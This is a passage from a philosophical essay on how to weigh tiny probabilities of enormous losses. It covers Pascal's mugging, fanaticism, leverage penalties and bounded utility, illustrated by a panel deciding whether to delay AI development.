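The loss of 1,000 units is now close to zero. The checkable benefit of 1 unit falls only to 0.99 if its error is small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The panel should therefore impose the delay.

Bigger claims can count for even less after the adjustment. When the error is as large as the estimate *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a claimed loss of 10 units counts for about 0.1, and one of a million units counts for about one millionth. Karnofsky welcomes this, because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm an unimaginable number.

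The result depends heavily on the normal prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to the argument, points out that such a prior rules out extreme values almost completely before anyone looks at the evidence. Ten standard deviations from the mean, the curve has fallen to about 10⁻²² of its peak height, and at a thousand, to about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. Yet the panel granted the witness a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of a billion units, which is inconsistent with this prior. If the panel adopts the prior, it has rejected the premise outright, and calling that a correction for error hides the disagreement over the premise.

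Experience doesn't support so thin a tail, either. The reply cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who noted that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich ones. Under a normal prior, such success would be nearly impossible. Shrinking an estimate can also count the same doubt twice, as it would if the witness had already considered how unlikely such claims usually are before arriving at one in a million.

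With a heavy-tailed prior, such as the standard example of the Cauchy distribution, extreme values are rare but still possible. The Cauchy curve also has a single peak, and half of its probability can lie between −1 and 1, but the chance of a loss of 1,000 units or more is about one in 3,000. If the panel uses this prior and changes nothing else, the witness's −1,000 becomes about −0.95. Delay is still the better option, but by only about 0.05 units.

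The weight given to a very large claimed loss depends on how fast the prior's tail shrinks. Under the Cauchy prior, the chance of a loss greater than *X* falls in proportion to 1/*X*, so a tenfold increase in the claimed loss leaves the adjusted value at about −0.95. Large claims eventually count for less if the tail falls faster, but if it falls more slowly they count for more, and the witness can win by claiming a larger loss. Karnofsky agrees that the tail's rate of decline is crucial, and thinks that slowly falling tails lead to strange results. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), for example, very heavy tails produced such unrealistic averages that the analysis used medians instead.

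No data exist on how likely a loss of a billion units is in general, so the panel can't look up the correct tail. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than his formula, and Amodei wrote that the adjustment would be hard to use for exact calculation, so its point was to show that explicit estimates mislead. The panel should use it the same way here, as a good reason not to take −1,000 literally but not as a reason to replace it with −0.001.

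### The argument that looks biggest

Even an honest estimate is likely to be too high if somebody picked it because it was high. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed. Their simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

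In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the mistake is believing the estimate for the best-looking option, not necessarily choosing that option. The curse can also affect the choice when some estimates are much rougher than others, because rougher estimates are more likely to come out far too high by luck.

This applies to the witness because people can imagine many unverifiable premises, and the panel mostly hears about those that seem to have enormous consequences. If three such premises all had no real consequences, and each estimate had an error of 1,000 units, the largest estimated loss would average 850 units. With a hundred premises, it would average about 2,500. The panel should therefore expect to hear a claimed loss of roughly 1,000 units even if none of these premises matters.

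The panel's own figure may be biased in the same way, though by less. If the panel compared several delays and chose two years because that looked best, the true benefit is probably a little below 1 unit. Smith and Winkler recommend the same kind of shrinkage as Karnofsky, and describe it as "disciplined skepticism". Shrinkage removes the bias if the prior is right. Before choosing a prior, the panel can at least ask how many other premises the witness considered, and what they implied about the delay.

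### A penalty for leverage

Robin Hanson proposed a more specific reason to doubt claims of enormous stakes. If *N* people exist, only a few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so before looking at any evidence, you should put the probability that you are one of those few at roughly 1/*N*. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty* in *Pascal's Muggle*.

If each of the witness's 10⁹ units stands for the welfare of one being, the penalty lowers the panel's credence from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁹. The expected loss is then 10⁻⁹ × 10⁹ = 1 unit, the same as the delay is worth on checkable grounds. Raising the stakes no longer helps the witness, because if the witness claimed that 10¹² beings would suffer, the credence would fall to 10⁻¹² and the expected loss would still be 1 unit. Only evidence can break the tie. For example, an observation ten times as likely if the premise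 is true as if it is false would raise the expected loss to 10 units.

The tie is only approximate because the penalty sets a rough scale. In Yudkowsky's version, several people may share responsibility for an outcome, and several decisions may affect each person, so the limit is 100/*N*. The panel's expected loss could then reach 100 units.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the penalty can make a claim so improbable that no evidence could persuade you of it. He imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars in return for saving a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. You refuse, because your prior that the stranger is honest is about one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky, and you still refuse, because no experience a human brain could have would be a googolplex times more likely if the stranger were honest than if not. Hallucination is always a likelier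 explanation. You would also have to reject simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy if they implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people.

The objection is convincing for numbers of that size but does not apply to the panel's. Yudkowsky estimates that the universe within our reach might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. The prior probability of being among the few who come early enough to affect all the rest is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Raising that to even odds takes 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and he thinks that a look around the room provides far more. A prior of 10⁻⁹ takes only 30 bits. People overcome similar odds whenever they run into a friend in a foreign city and recognise the face. The witness lacks evidence, but the penalty would not stop the panel from listening if some turned up.

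Yudkowsky also found a partial solution for the larger cases. When the sky opens, you could raise your probability a billionfold, multiply it by the lives at stake, and pay the five dollars, while still being almost certain that the stranger is lying. He suspected this was too clever, but he could not find a better prior than one that penalises both leverage and complexity.

Another complaint is that people adopt such priors only because they dislike the alternative. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, an essay sympathetic to the approach, admits that this seems backwards, since we should form our beliefs before deciding what to do. It argues that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, also rests on no evidence, and that nobody could learn from experience without an assumption of this kind. One reader replied that usefulness alone would equally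 justify many odd variations on Occam's razor. The original complaint applies less to Hanson's penalty than to most such priors, because the penalty comes from counting how many people could hold a decisive position.

That count, however, depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. Someone who follows the self-indication assumption multiplies the weight of a world by the number of people in it, *N*, and then divides by *N* because only about one of them is in the decisive position. The two steps cancel, so the penalty disappears. The panel can therefore use the leverage penalty only if it rejects self-indication and also rejects the reasoning that made the simulation hypothesis 99.7% likely, which relies on it.

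### Evidence that bears on the question indirectly

Some observations can shift the odds on a premise without settling it. The size of the shift depends on how much likelier the observation is if the premise is true than if it is false. If the premise is that we live in a perfect simulation, every observation is equally likely either way, so the odds never change. Other premises have parts that astronomers can study.

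Cosmology bears on the first link of the cosmic host chain, that a host exists. If astronomers proved that the universe was infinite, and the panel took this as proof that a host existed, the probability of that link would rise from 50% to 100%, but the probability of the whole chain would rise only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

Cosmology could also change Schwitzgebel's credence that he is a Boltzmann brain. Such brains might far outnumber ordinary people in an infinite universe that keeps fluctuating at random, but there might be none in a universe that eventually settles down. He keeps his credence at 0.1% because he doesn't think cosmologists know enough to rule out endless fluctuation. He also doesn't think cosmological evidence that he is a Boltzmann brain can be dismissed as self-undermining on the grounds that a Boltzmann brain's beliefs about cosmology would be worthless. He compares the case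 to someone who knows the outside world only through video feeds. If the feeds show evidence that they are unreliable, that person should trust them less, and would be foolish to dismiss the evidence because it came from a feed.

Searches for alien technology that find nothing have only a modest effect on the probability that it exists. For example, a panel might be 50% confident that a certain kind of alien technology exists. If a search with a 1% chance of detecting existing technology of that kind finds nothing, the panel's confidence should fall to 49.7%. With a 90% chance of detection, it would fall to 9%, but such a search would have to cover most of the places and signals where the technology might show up.

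Failed searches would lower the probability of the witness's premise far more slowly. If the premise required alien technology, and each search had an independent 1% chance of finding that technology if it existed, the panel would need almost 700 failed searches to go from one in a million to one in a billion. A successful search would raise the probability, since the panel would then know that the aliens existed. The panel would still have to estimate whether they would harm us or take the space we might settle, and what difference two years would make.

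## Checking whether a tiny probability is deciding the matter

The panel struggles to choose between one in a million and one in a billion only because its verdict depends on such a number. Many arguments from unverifiable premises don't depend on a tiny probability, so the panel should find out whether it needs a rule for tiny probabilities before picking one.

### Removing the least probable outcomes

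To find out, the panel lists the possible outcomes of its decision, with a probability and a value for each, and works out which option is best. It then removes the outcomes one at a time, starting with the least probable, and notes when the best option changes. With the witness's argument, it changes as soon as the panel removes the one-in-a-million loss, because the value of the delay rises from −999 units to 1.

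The panel's verdict may change when it ignores an unlikely outcome, even if its reasoning is sound. The garden-party hosts rent a tent because of a 20% chance of rain, and they wouldn't if they ignored that chance. The important question is how much probability the panel has to remove before the verdict changes.

The answer can depend on how finely the panel divides the outcomes. The hosts could make an everyday risk look negligible by splitting rain into a thousand kinds, by starting time and heaviness, each with a 0.02% chance. They can avoid this by grouping outcomes that are about equally bad.

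A more serious difficulty is that most real choices only slightly change a risk that exists anyway. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) gives the example of voting. Your candidate has a fair chance of winning whether or not you vote, and your vote raises that chance very slightly. Suppose that the chance of losing 10⁹ units is 10% without the delay and 10.0001% with it. The delay still adds an expected loss of 1,000 units, but no outcome on the panel's list has a probability below 10%.

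The panel should therefore list the cases in which its decision makes a difference. In about 10% of cases the loss happens either way, in about 90% it never happens, and in one case in a million it happens only because of the delay. Leaving out the one-in-a-million case changes the verdict. However, Tarsney mentions that if history is very sensitive to small changes, any decision may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The panel should then subtract one chance from the other and test the difference.

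This test can tell the panel that a tiny probability is deciding the matter, but not whether to let it. Philosophers disagree about that.

### The mugger and the wager

Yudkowsky described the standard example in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

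You can be almost certain that the stranger is lying, but no ordinary tiny probability offsets that many deaths. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying the deaths by that probability leaves a number practically as large.

The trick works because a huge number can have a short description. One precise version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis less probability if the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. An extra arrow makes the program only a little longer but the threatened death toll vastly greater, so the death toll grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that followed such a rule literally, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. In 2009 Bostrom retold the story with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he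 talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an enormously long and happy life.

In his seventeenth-century wager, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every earthly loss. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Every choice then carries some chance of an infinite reward, and it is easy to argue that these rewards cancel out.

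The mugging is harder to dismiss in this way because its stakes are finite. If paying is even slightly more likely to save those people than to kill them, the difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still enormous. Readers of the post disagreed about whether there is any difference. One saw no reason to think that refusing was more dangerous than paying, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

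The witness's argument has the same structure, though it involves neither a threat nor magic. The loss is finite, and whenever the panel assigns it a lower probability, the witness can name a bigger loss. The witness may well be sincere, which removes one good reason for distrust but doesn't change how the panel calculates the expected loss.

### What fanaticism claims

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as follows:

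For every probability ε > 0 and every finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* such that getting *V* with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value and sees no limit to how valuable an outcome can be must accept this, because any *V* greater than *v*/ε is large enough. At a probability of one in a million, *V* must be more than a million units to outweigh a certain 1 unit. The panel is worried about a loss, so it needs a version of the definition for losses, on which a certain loss, however large, is better than a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater loss.

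Fanatics are committed only to the claim that some stakes are high enough to make up for a tiny probability, and the witness's stakes may not be. Suppose the panel's disutility rises with the square root of a loss. A loss of 10⁹ units then has a disutility of about 31,600, and a one-in-a-million chance of that loss has an expected disutility of about 0.03. If the benefit of delay has a utility of 1, the panel should keep the delay. The panel would still be fanatical, because a loss of more than 10¹² units at the same probability would change its mind.

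### The devil's trades

The simplest argument for fanaticism moves in small steps. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) opens with a version in which a dying person receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. The next ticket gives 100 years, but its chance of working is lower by another thousandth, and so on.

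Each trade looks like an obvious improvement, but after 50,000 trades the person's ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night. About 13,800 trades would lower the chance to the witness's one in a million.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

| Kind of theory | What its supporters must accept about the trades |
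|---|---|
| Reckless | All the trades are worth making, so a near-certainty of dying tonight is better than a certain year of life. This is fanaticism under another name. |
| Timid | At some point, a slight drop in probability is too high a price for any increase in the payoff, however large. |
| Non-transitive | Each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first. |

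Most philosophers find the non-transitive option incoherent, so the choice is usually between recklessness and timidity. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the trouble with timidity using a machine that has a 10% chance of running and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer offers to modify it so that, when it runs, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. If it runs, the modified machine will almost certainly save ten times as many people as the original, and at worst it will save one fewer.

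The engineer keeps modifying the machine in the same way. Each modification multiplies the number of people it could save by ten, but it saves one person fewer if the fault occurs. After a thousand modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if the fault occurs. Someone who is timid about saving lives may have to say that this machine is no better than the original, even though every modification was clearly worth making.

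To ignore the witness however high the stakes, the panel would have to be timid about losses, which seems even worse to Beckstead and Thomas. Such timidity means sometimes refusing to make a catastrophe vastly smaller because doing so would make it very slightly more likely.

In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett (2024) compares the devil's argument to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, cutting a probability that matters by a thousandth never seems to make it negligible, but it doesn't follow that every probability matters. Barrett defends moderation, the view that some probabilities are negligible and that the boundary is vague. Others who want to avoid fanaticism, such as Bottomley and Williamson (2025), are willing to deny that a bigger prize can always make up for a slight loss of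 probability.

Barrett's reply explains well why every trade looks attractive, but it is less useful as advice. The dying person still has to stop at a particular ticket, and the panel still has to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance is negligible.

### Whether ancient Egypt matters

Philosophers first used the ancient Egyptians to argue against the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the Egyptians were, since their lives count towards the average. This seems absurd, because nothing anyone does now can affect them. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to much the same absurdity.

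Barrett explains the argument with an example that has five equally likely cases. One option saves one life for certain, and the other has a 20% chance of saving 1,000. The 20% stands in for a tiny probability, to keep the number of cases small. Suppose someone prefers to save the one life for certain, and nobody knows how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
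|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives in Egypt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the certain life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Both options give the same chance of totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The remaining total is 1,000 with the gamble and 5 with the certain life. The gamble is therefore better by *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. So this person should take the gamble if they are uncertain about Egypt in this way, and the certain life if they know Egypt was empty. For a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance, the table would need a million columns, but the reasoning would be the same.

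The step from here to fanaticism requires *separability*, the principle that adding the same unaffected background to two options never changes which is better. But the philosopher Jeffrey Russell found that full separability contradicts stochastic dominance, whether or not one is a fanatic, so the two together cannot support any conclusion.

The contradiction involves the *St Petersburg game*, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. One ticket lets you play this game if a separate coin lands heads, and another lets you play if that coin lands tails. The tickets are equally good. Now suppose each comes with an extra heads ticket, and the same tosses decide every prize.

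- Two heads tickets pay nothing half the time. Otherwise they pay double, which gives a 1/4 chance of 4 units, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on.
- A tails ticket and a heads ticket always pay exactly one prize, which gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on.

The two pairs are the same except that the mixed pair pays 2 units where the matching pair pays nothing. Adding the same thing to two equally good tickets has therefore made one better than the other, which violates separability.

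Wilkinson repairs the argument by applying separability only when the background is statistically independent of the options. The background in the table isn't independent, because the gamble pays off exactly when Egypt has no good lives. But independent uncertainty can also make the long shot dominate if its spread is wide enough. For the distributions Wilkinson uses, a spread of *v*/ε is enough, or a million units in the panel's case. He defends the narrower principle by pointing out that the background, however it turned out, would add the same amount to both options, so learning about it would leave the panel with the same comparison.

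Barrett objects that the background is rarely quite independent, because uncertain facts about physics or human nature could affect both how the Egyptians lived and how our choices turn out. Wilkinson's principle would therefore often fail to apply in practice. Barrett prefers to judge each option only by the difference it makes to what would have happened anyway. The Egyptians then have no bearing on the choice, and one can still turn down long shots. He admits that this view sometimes violates stochastic dominance. For example, if Egypt were the background in the table, someone who thought a 20% chance negligible would save the one life, although the gamble gives a better spread of totals.

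Another response is to deny that facts are always irrelevant when the decision doesn't affect them. For example, it seems reasonable to take fewer risks with humanity's survival if there is no other intelligent life anywhere, because our extinction might then leave the universe empty forever. But this view would be awkward for the panel, which might have to consider how well aliens are doing in galaxies nobody will ever reach before it could rule on a two-year delay.

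Together with stochastic dominance, Wilkinson's principle also implies nearly all the conclusions of expected value theory, so anyone who accepts it must give up almost all caution about risk. Many people think some caution is rational, which gives them a reason to doubt the principle.

### A million small gains

Tarsney argues against people who think rationality forbids fanaticism. To resist it in realistic choices, he says, they must hold that some guaranteed improvement is always better than a sufficiently small shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, whatever those outcomes are. A series of trades shows the problem with this view. In the table, which uses three equally likely cases, a one-in-three chance stands in for a negligible one.

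| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If you start with 4 units in each of three equally likely cases, you can be offered three trades that each add 1 unit in every case and then take 4 away in a different one. If you ignore one-in-three chances, every trade looks like a gain, but after all three you have 3 units for certain instead of 4. The same can happen with a million equally likely cases. Each trade adds 1 unit in every case and then takes 1,000,001 away in a different one, so the chance of that loss is one in a million. After a million trades, you are certain to be 1 unit worse off.

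People who always accept such trades prefer each position to the one before, yet they must also prefer the first position to the last. To avoid this circle, they must give up one of three principles: that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that any outcome could be better. Tarsney thinks the first is the easiest to give up, since a circle of a million steps would be hard for anyone to exploit, but he still considers giving it up a serious drawback.

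He does not conclude that fanaticism is true. In his view, people may have no settled preference between a sure gain and a long shot, as long as they remember their past choices. Someone could accept 999,999 of the trades and refuse only the last, the one that would make a loss certain. This avoids the contradiction but leaves the panel free to rule either way. The argument also does not affect the narrower claim that a guaranteed good can be better than a tiny chance of anything at all.

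Tiny risks add up when a panel accepts many of them. A panel that accepts a single one-in-a-million risk of harm will almost certainly see no harm from it, but if it accepts a million independent risks of that size, the chance that at least one of the harms occurs is about 63%.

### What fanatics have to accept

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because of cases like this one from Barrett. A donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research into a mythical substance, which has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has the same expected value as creating a billion happy lives for certain, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing, so funding it seems crazy.

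Philosophers disagree about how far to trust this reaction. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people cannot grasp such large numbers, and that they may be reacting to doubts about the evidence that the example tells them to set aside. Barrett answers that his conviction grows stronger the more he thinks about it. In the panel's case, the doubts about the evidence are real, so any reluctance to follow the witness is weak evidence against fanaticism itself.

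The St Petersburg game poses a more technical problem. It pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, and so on, so its expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value must therefore prefer playing the game to receiving any prize it could pay.

Beckstead and Thomas show that all fanatics face a similar problem, whether or not they maximise expected value. For any first prize, fanaticism implies that there is a second prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers a 1/2 chance of the second prize, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is therefore better than any prize it can pay out.

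The philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs used this to show how a fanatic could be led to keep giving money away, in an example Barrett retells. Suppose you value money without limit and hold a ticket for a St Petersburg game with prizes in dollars. You would pay a few cents to exchange it for a ticket to a separate game that pays $1 more at every stage. You play the second game and win, say, $9. Since you prefer an unplayed game to any finite sum, you will now pay $1,000, or any other amount, to exchange your winnings for the original ticket. However the coin lands, you end up with the ticket you started with and less money.

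Fanatics also have trouble with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of some finite good is better than a certain utopia, then the same chance of an infinite good must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If its members were fanatics, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to looking for it instead of building the utopia they could have had. Arguments about gods, simulators and infinite universes often involve infinite payoffs, so a fanatical panel might soon have to disregard the witness's billion units.

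Fanatics can reply that the St Petersburg problems need infinitely many possible prizes, and that intuition is a poor guide to infinity. The panel's witness, by contrast, describes only two outcomes. Tarsney also notes that Zachary Goodsell has constructed a consistent theory that allows unlimited utilities and keeps many standard principles of rational choice, though it gives up an infinite version of one of them. The St Petersburg game is therefore a real objection to fanaticism, but it doesn't refute it.

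Barrett shows that moderates, who ignore small probabilities, can also lose money for certain. They may pay for one box and then, whatever they learn, pay again to exchange it for another that they could have had free at the start. He argues that fanatics are worse off because there is no limit to what they can lose. That is a fair point, but it shows only that moderates have less to lose. A small probability is not enough for the panel to dismiss the witness, though the witness cannot claim that reason compels the panel to give way.

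### Whether the case for slowing AI is a mugging

Expert estimates of the danger from AI are much higher than the tiny probabilities in a Pascal's mugging, which is what people who want AI to develop quickly often call the case for slowing it. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests, gave a median of 0.38%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and any of these figures could be badly wrong, but even the lowest is 3,800 times the witness's one in a million.

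The size of the danger is only half of the test, which also depends on how much a delay would reduce it. Suppose that two years of extra safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.5%, that a catastrophe would cost 400 units, and that the delay itself costs 1 unit in late medicine. The delay is then worth

(0.005 × 400) − 1 = 1 unit,

which could be where the panel's original figure came from. If the panel crosses out the one case in 200 in which the delay prevents a catastrophe, the value falls to −1 and the verdict changes.

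So even the checkable case for delay may depend on a fairly small probability. But people often act on smaller ones. Most Americans wear seat belts, though fewer than one in 8,000 dies on the roads in a year. One in 200 is also 5,000 times as likely as the witness's loss. A panel that wants to impose the delay because of the first probability and disregard the second has to explain why its threshold for acting lies between them.

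The charge is stronger against an individual's reasons for working on the problem. Suppose a campaigner has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether the delay happens. Her chance of preventing a catastrophe is then one in two billion, which is well into the range where fanatics and moderates disagree. A voter in a large country can be in a similar position. Both differ from the mugger's victim because their chances add up. Ten million campaigners with independent chances like hers would probably change the decision, while ten million people who each paid the mugger would almost certainly save nobody.

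Some arguments for reducing the risk do look like Pascal's muggings. Tarsney quotes a calculation in which Bostrom supposes that the future could hold 10⁵² lives and gives that estimate a 1% chance of being correct. On those numbers, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than many billions of lives. People don't need such a calculation to worry about a 5% risk to everyone alive, but they would need something like it to justify slowing AI for the smallest reduction in danger, whatever else was lost.

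### A likely premise with an unlikely link

The probability to test is the probability that a two-year delay changes what simulators do. This is different from the probability of the simulation hypothesis itself, which seems to pass the test easily, since some people put it at about 20% and Bostrom puts it at one third.

Suppose the panel accepts the 20%. It thinks there is a 1% chance that simulators would care how fast we build AI, and a 0.1% chance that, if they do, two years would change their behaviour. Multiplying the three gives two in a million. The change could also go either way, since simulators might end our world once superintelligence appears or abandon it if progress stalls. If the panel thinks it 51% likely that the change would be for the worse and 49% likely that it would be for the better, the net probability of harm is

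0.2 × 0.01 × 0.001 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 4 × 10⁻⁸.

With 10⁹ units at stake either way, the expected loss is 40 units, still far more than the 1 unit that favours delay. Although the starting premise has a probability of 20%, the verdict now depends on the gap between 51% and 49%, for which the panel has no evidence.

In the cosmic host argument too, the premises could hold without the policy changing the outcome. The panel's chain of six claims had a 1.6% chance of holding. If the delay adds one percentage point to the chance that humanity never builds superintelligence, the chance that all six claims hold and the delay causes humanity never to build it is about one in 6,400. That is close to the risk of dying on the roads, so the panel has no good reason to call it negligible. If a fixed end date for the delay cut that increase to 0.01 percentage points, the chance would fall to about one in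 640,000. How the panel treats tiny probabilities would then matter, whereas at one in 6,400 it hardly does.

Tomasik's argument that most lives like ours may be in short simulations works the other way round. If there are 999 simulated panels for every real one, each panel has only a 0.1% chance of being the one with a far future to lose. If a panel crosses out the least probable case, it removes the witness's loss and keeps the near-term benefits of delay, which occur in every copy. So a panel can't reject Tomasik's argument on the grounds that a tiny probability is deciding the matter.

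## Putting a ceiling on how much any outcome can count

If the panel doesn't want a one-in-a-million chance to decide the matter, it can leave the probability unchanged and limit how much the outcome counts. It can do this with *bounded utility*, a utility scale with a ceiling and a floor that no outcome can pass. The witness describes a loss, so the floor applies. However large the loss, it can count for no more than a fixed amount, and a small enough probability of it counts for almost nothing.

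### Why some axioms require a limit

Limited utility is the standard view in decision theory, for reasons that have little to do with mugging cases. The usual argument for maximising expected utility starts from four axioms associated with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A rational person can compare any two options (completeness). If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z (transitivity). If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to one with the same chance of Y, when the gambles are otherwise identical (independence). If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them (continuity). Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility.

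Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that continuity is the axiom that rules out unlimited utility. The St Petersburg game, with prizes in utility that keep doubling, has infinite expected utility. So does a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it and otherwise getting nothing. Continuity requires some chance of playing to be small enough to be worse than one unit of utility for certain, but no chance is that small. If utility has a ceiling, nobody can construct such a game, because its prizes can't keep doubling.

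This argument depends on a game with infinitely many possible prizes. Someone who applies the axioms only to choices with finitely many outcomes, such as the panel's, can satisfy them with an unlimited scale. The axioms therefore give the panel a reason to adopt a limit only if it wants one theory for every choice it could face.

### Limited value and limited utility

A person who adopts a limit may be claiming that value itself has a limit, so that once the world contains enough happy lives, adding another makes the world almost no better. Or they may be claiming that value has no limit, but the utility used in choosing between risks does.

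The claim about value is more plausible for some goods than for others. Beckstead and Thomas allow that extra years might eventually stop adding much to a single life, though they doubt it. The claim is harder to believe about the number of people helped, since helping a thousand people seems to do a thousand times as much good as helping one. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less after a great deal of it.

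The claim about utility avoids these difficulties. The panel can agree that losing 10⁹ units is a million times as bad as losing 1,000, and still refuse to give the larger loss a million times the weight when it is only a possibility. But the panel then needs another justification for the limit. The obvious one is caution about risk, which fits gains better than losses. A ceiling on gains makes people prefer a safe prize to a gamble on a larger one, but a floor on losses makes them risk a larger disaster for a chance to avoid a smaller one. This is because a disaster already near the floor can hardly count for more if it grows.

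Other kinds of caution don't produce a limit. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes of each option. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this theory still leads to fanaticism if utility has no limit. It would make matters worse for the panel by giving extra weight to the witness's loss, which is the worst outcome on the panel's list.

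### The panel with a limit of 1,000

A simple formula for bounded utility is

u(*x*) = *x* / (1 + |*x*|/*B*),

where *x* is the number of units gained or lost, |*x*| is its size regardless of sign, and *B* is the limit. Suppose the panel sets *B* at 1,000. Small amounts then count almost in full, and large ones approach 1,000 without reaching it.

| Units lost | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.999 |
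| 10 | −9.9 |
| 1,000 | −500 |
| 1,000,000 | −999.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | −999.999 |

The witness's loss counts as about −1,000, and at a probability of one in a million it contributes −0.001. The benefit of delay still counts as almost 1, so the panel should impose the delay. Even an infinite loss would contribute only −0.001 at that probability, so the witness can no longer win by naming a bigger loss, as they could when disutility rose with the square root of the loss.

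The break-even probability rises from one in a billion to about one in a thousand, and it again depends on the checkable evidence. If new safety research showed the delay to be worth 10 units, the panel should impose it even if the premise had a probability of almost 1%. Without a limit, that research would not have changed the decision.

A limit does not protect against a premise that is strange but not very unlikely. At a probability of 1%, the witness's loss would contribute −10, and the panel should reject the delay. But the panel's illustrative figure for the chance that all six claims in the cosmic host argument held and the delay prevented superintelligence for good was about one in 6,400. If that outcome counts as −1,000, it contributes about −0.16, which is too little to justify rejecting the delay.

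Small contributions can also add up. If the witness returned with a thousand independent premises, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a similar loss, the chance that at least one was true would be about one in a thousand, and the panel would be back at its break-even point. Kosonen similarly concedes that a person with bounded utility would pay Pascal's mugger something, and might eventually lose everything if the mugger kept coming back.

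### When the world already contains a great deal of value

So far the panel has measured gains and losses from zero. But if its limit applies to the total value of the world, it has to include the value that exists whatever it decides. Suppose other civilisations already account for 10¹² units. A loss of 10⁹ would reduce the total by a thousandth. Over that range the utility curve is almost flat and almost straight, so it shrinks the gain and the loss by nearly the same factor. The unit gained from delay counts as about 10⁻¹⁸. The loss counts as about 10⁻⁹, which becomes 10⁻¹⁵ when multiplied by its one-in-a-million probability. The expected loss is still about 1,000 times the gain, as it was without a limit, so the witness's argument still holds.

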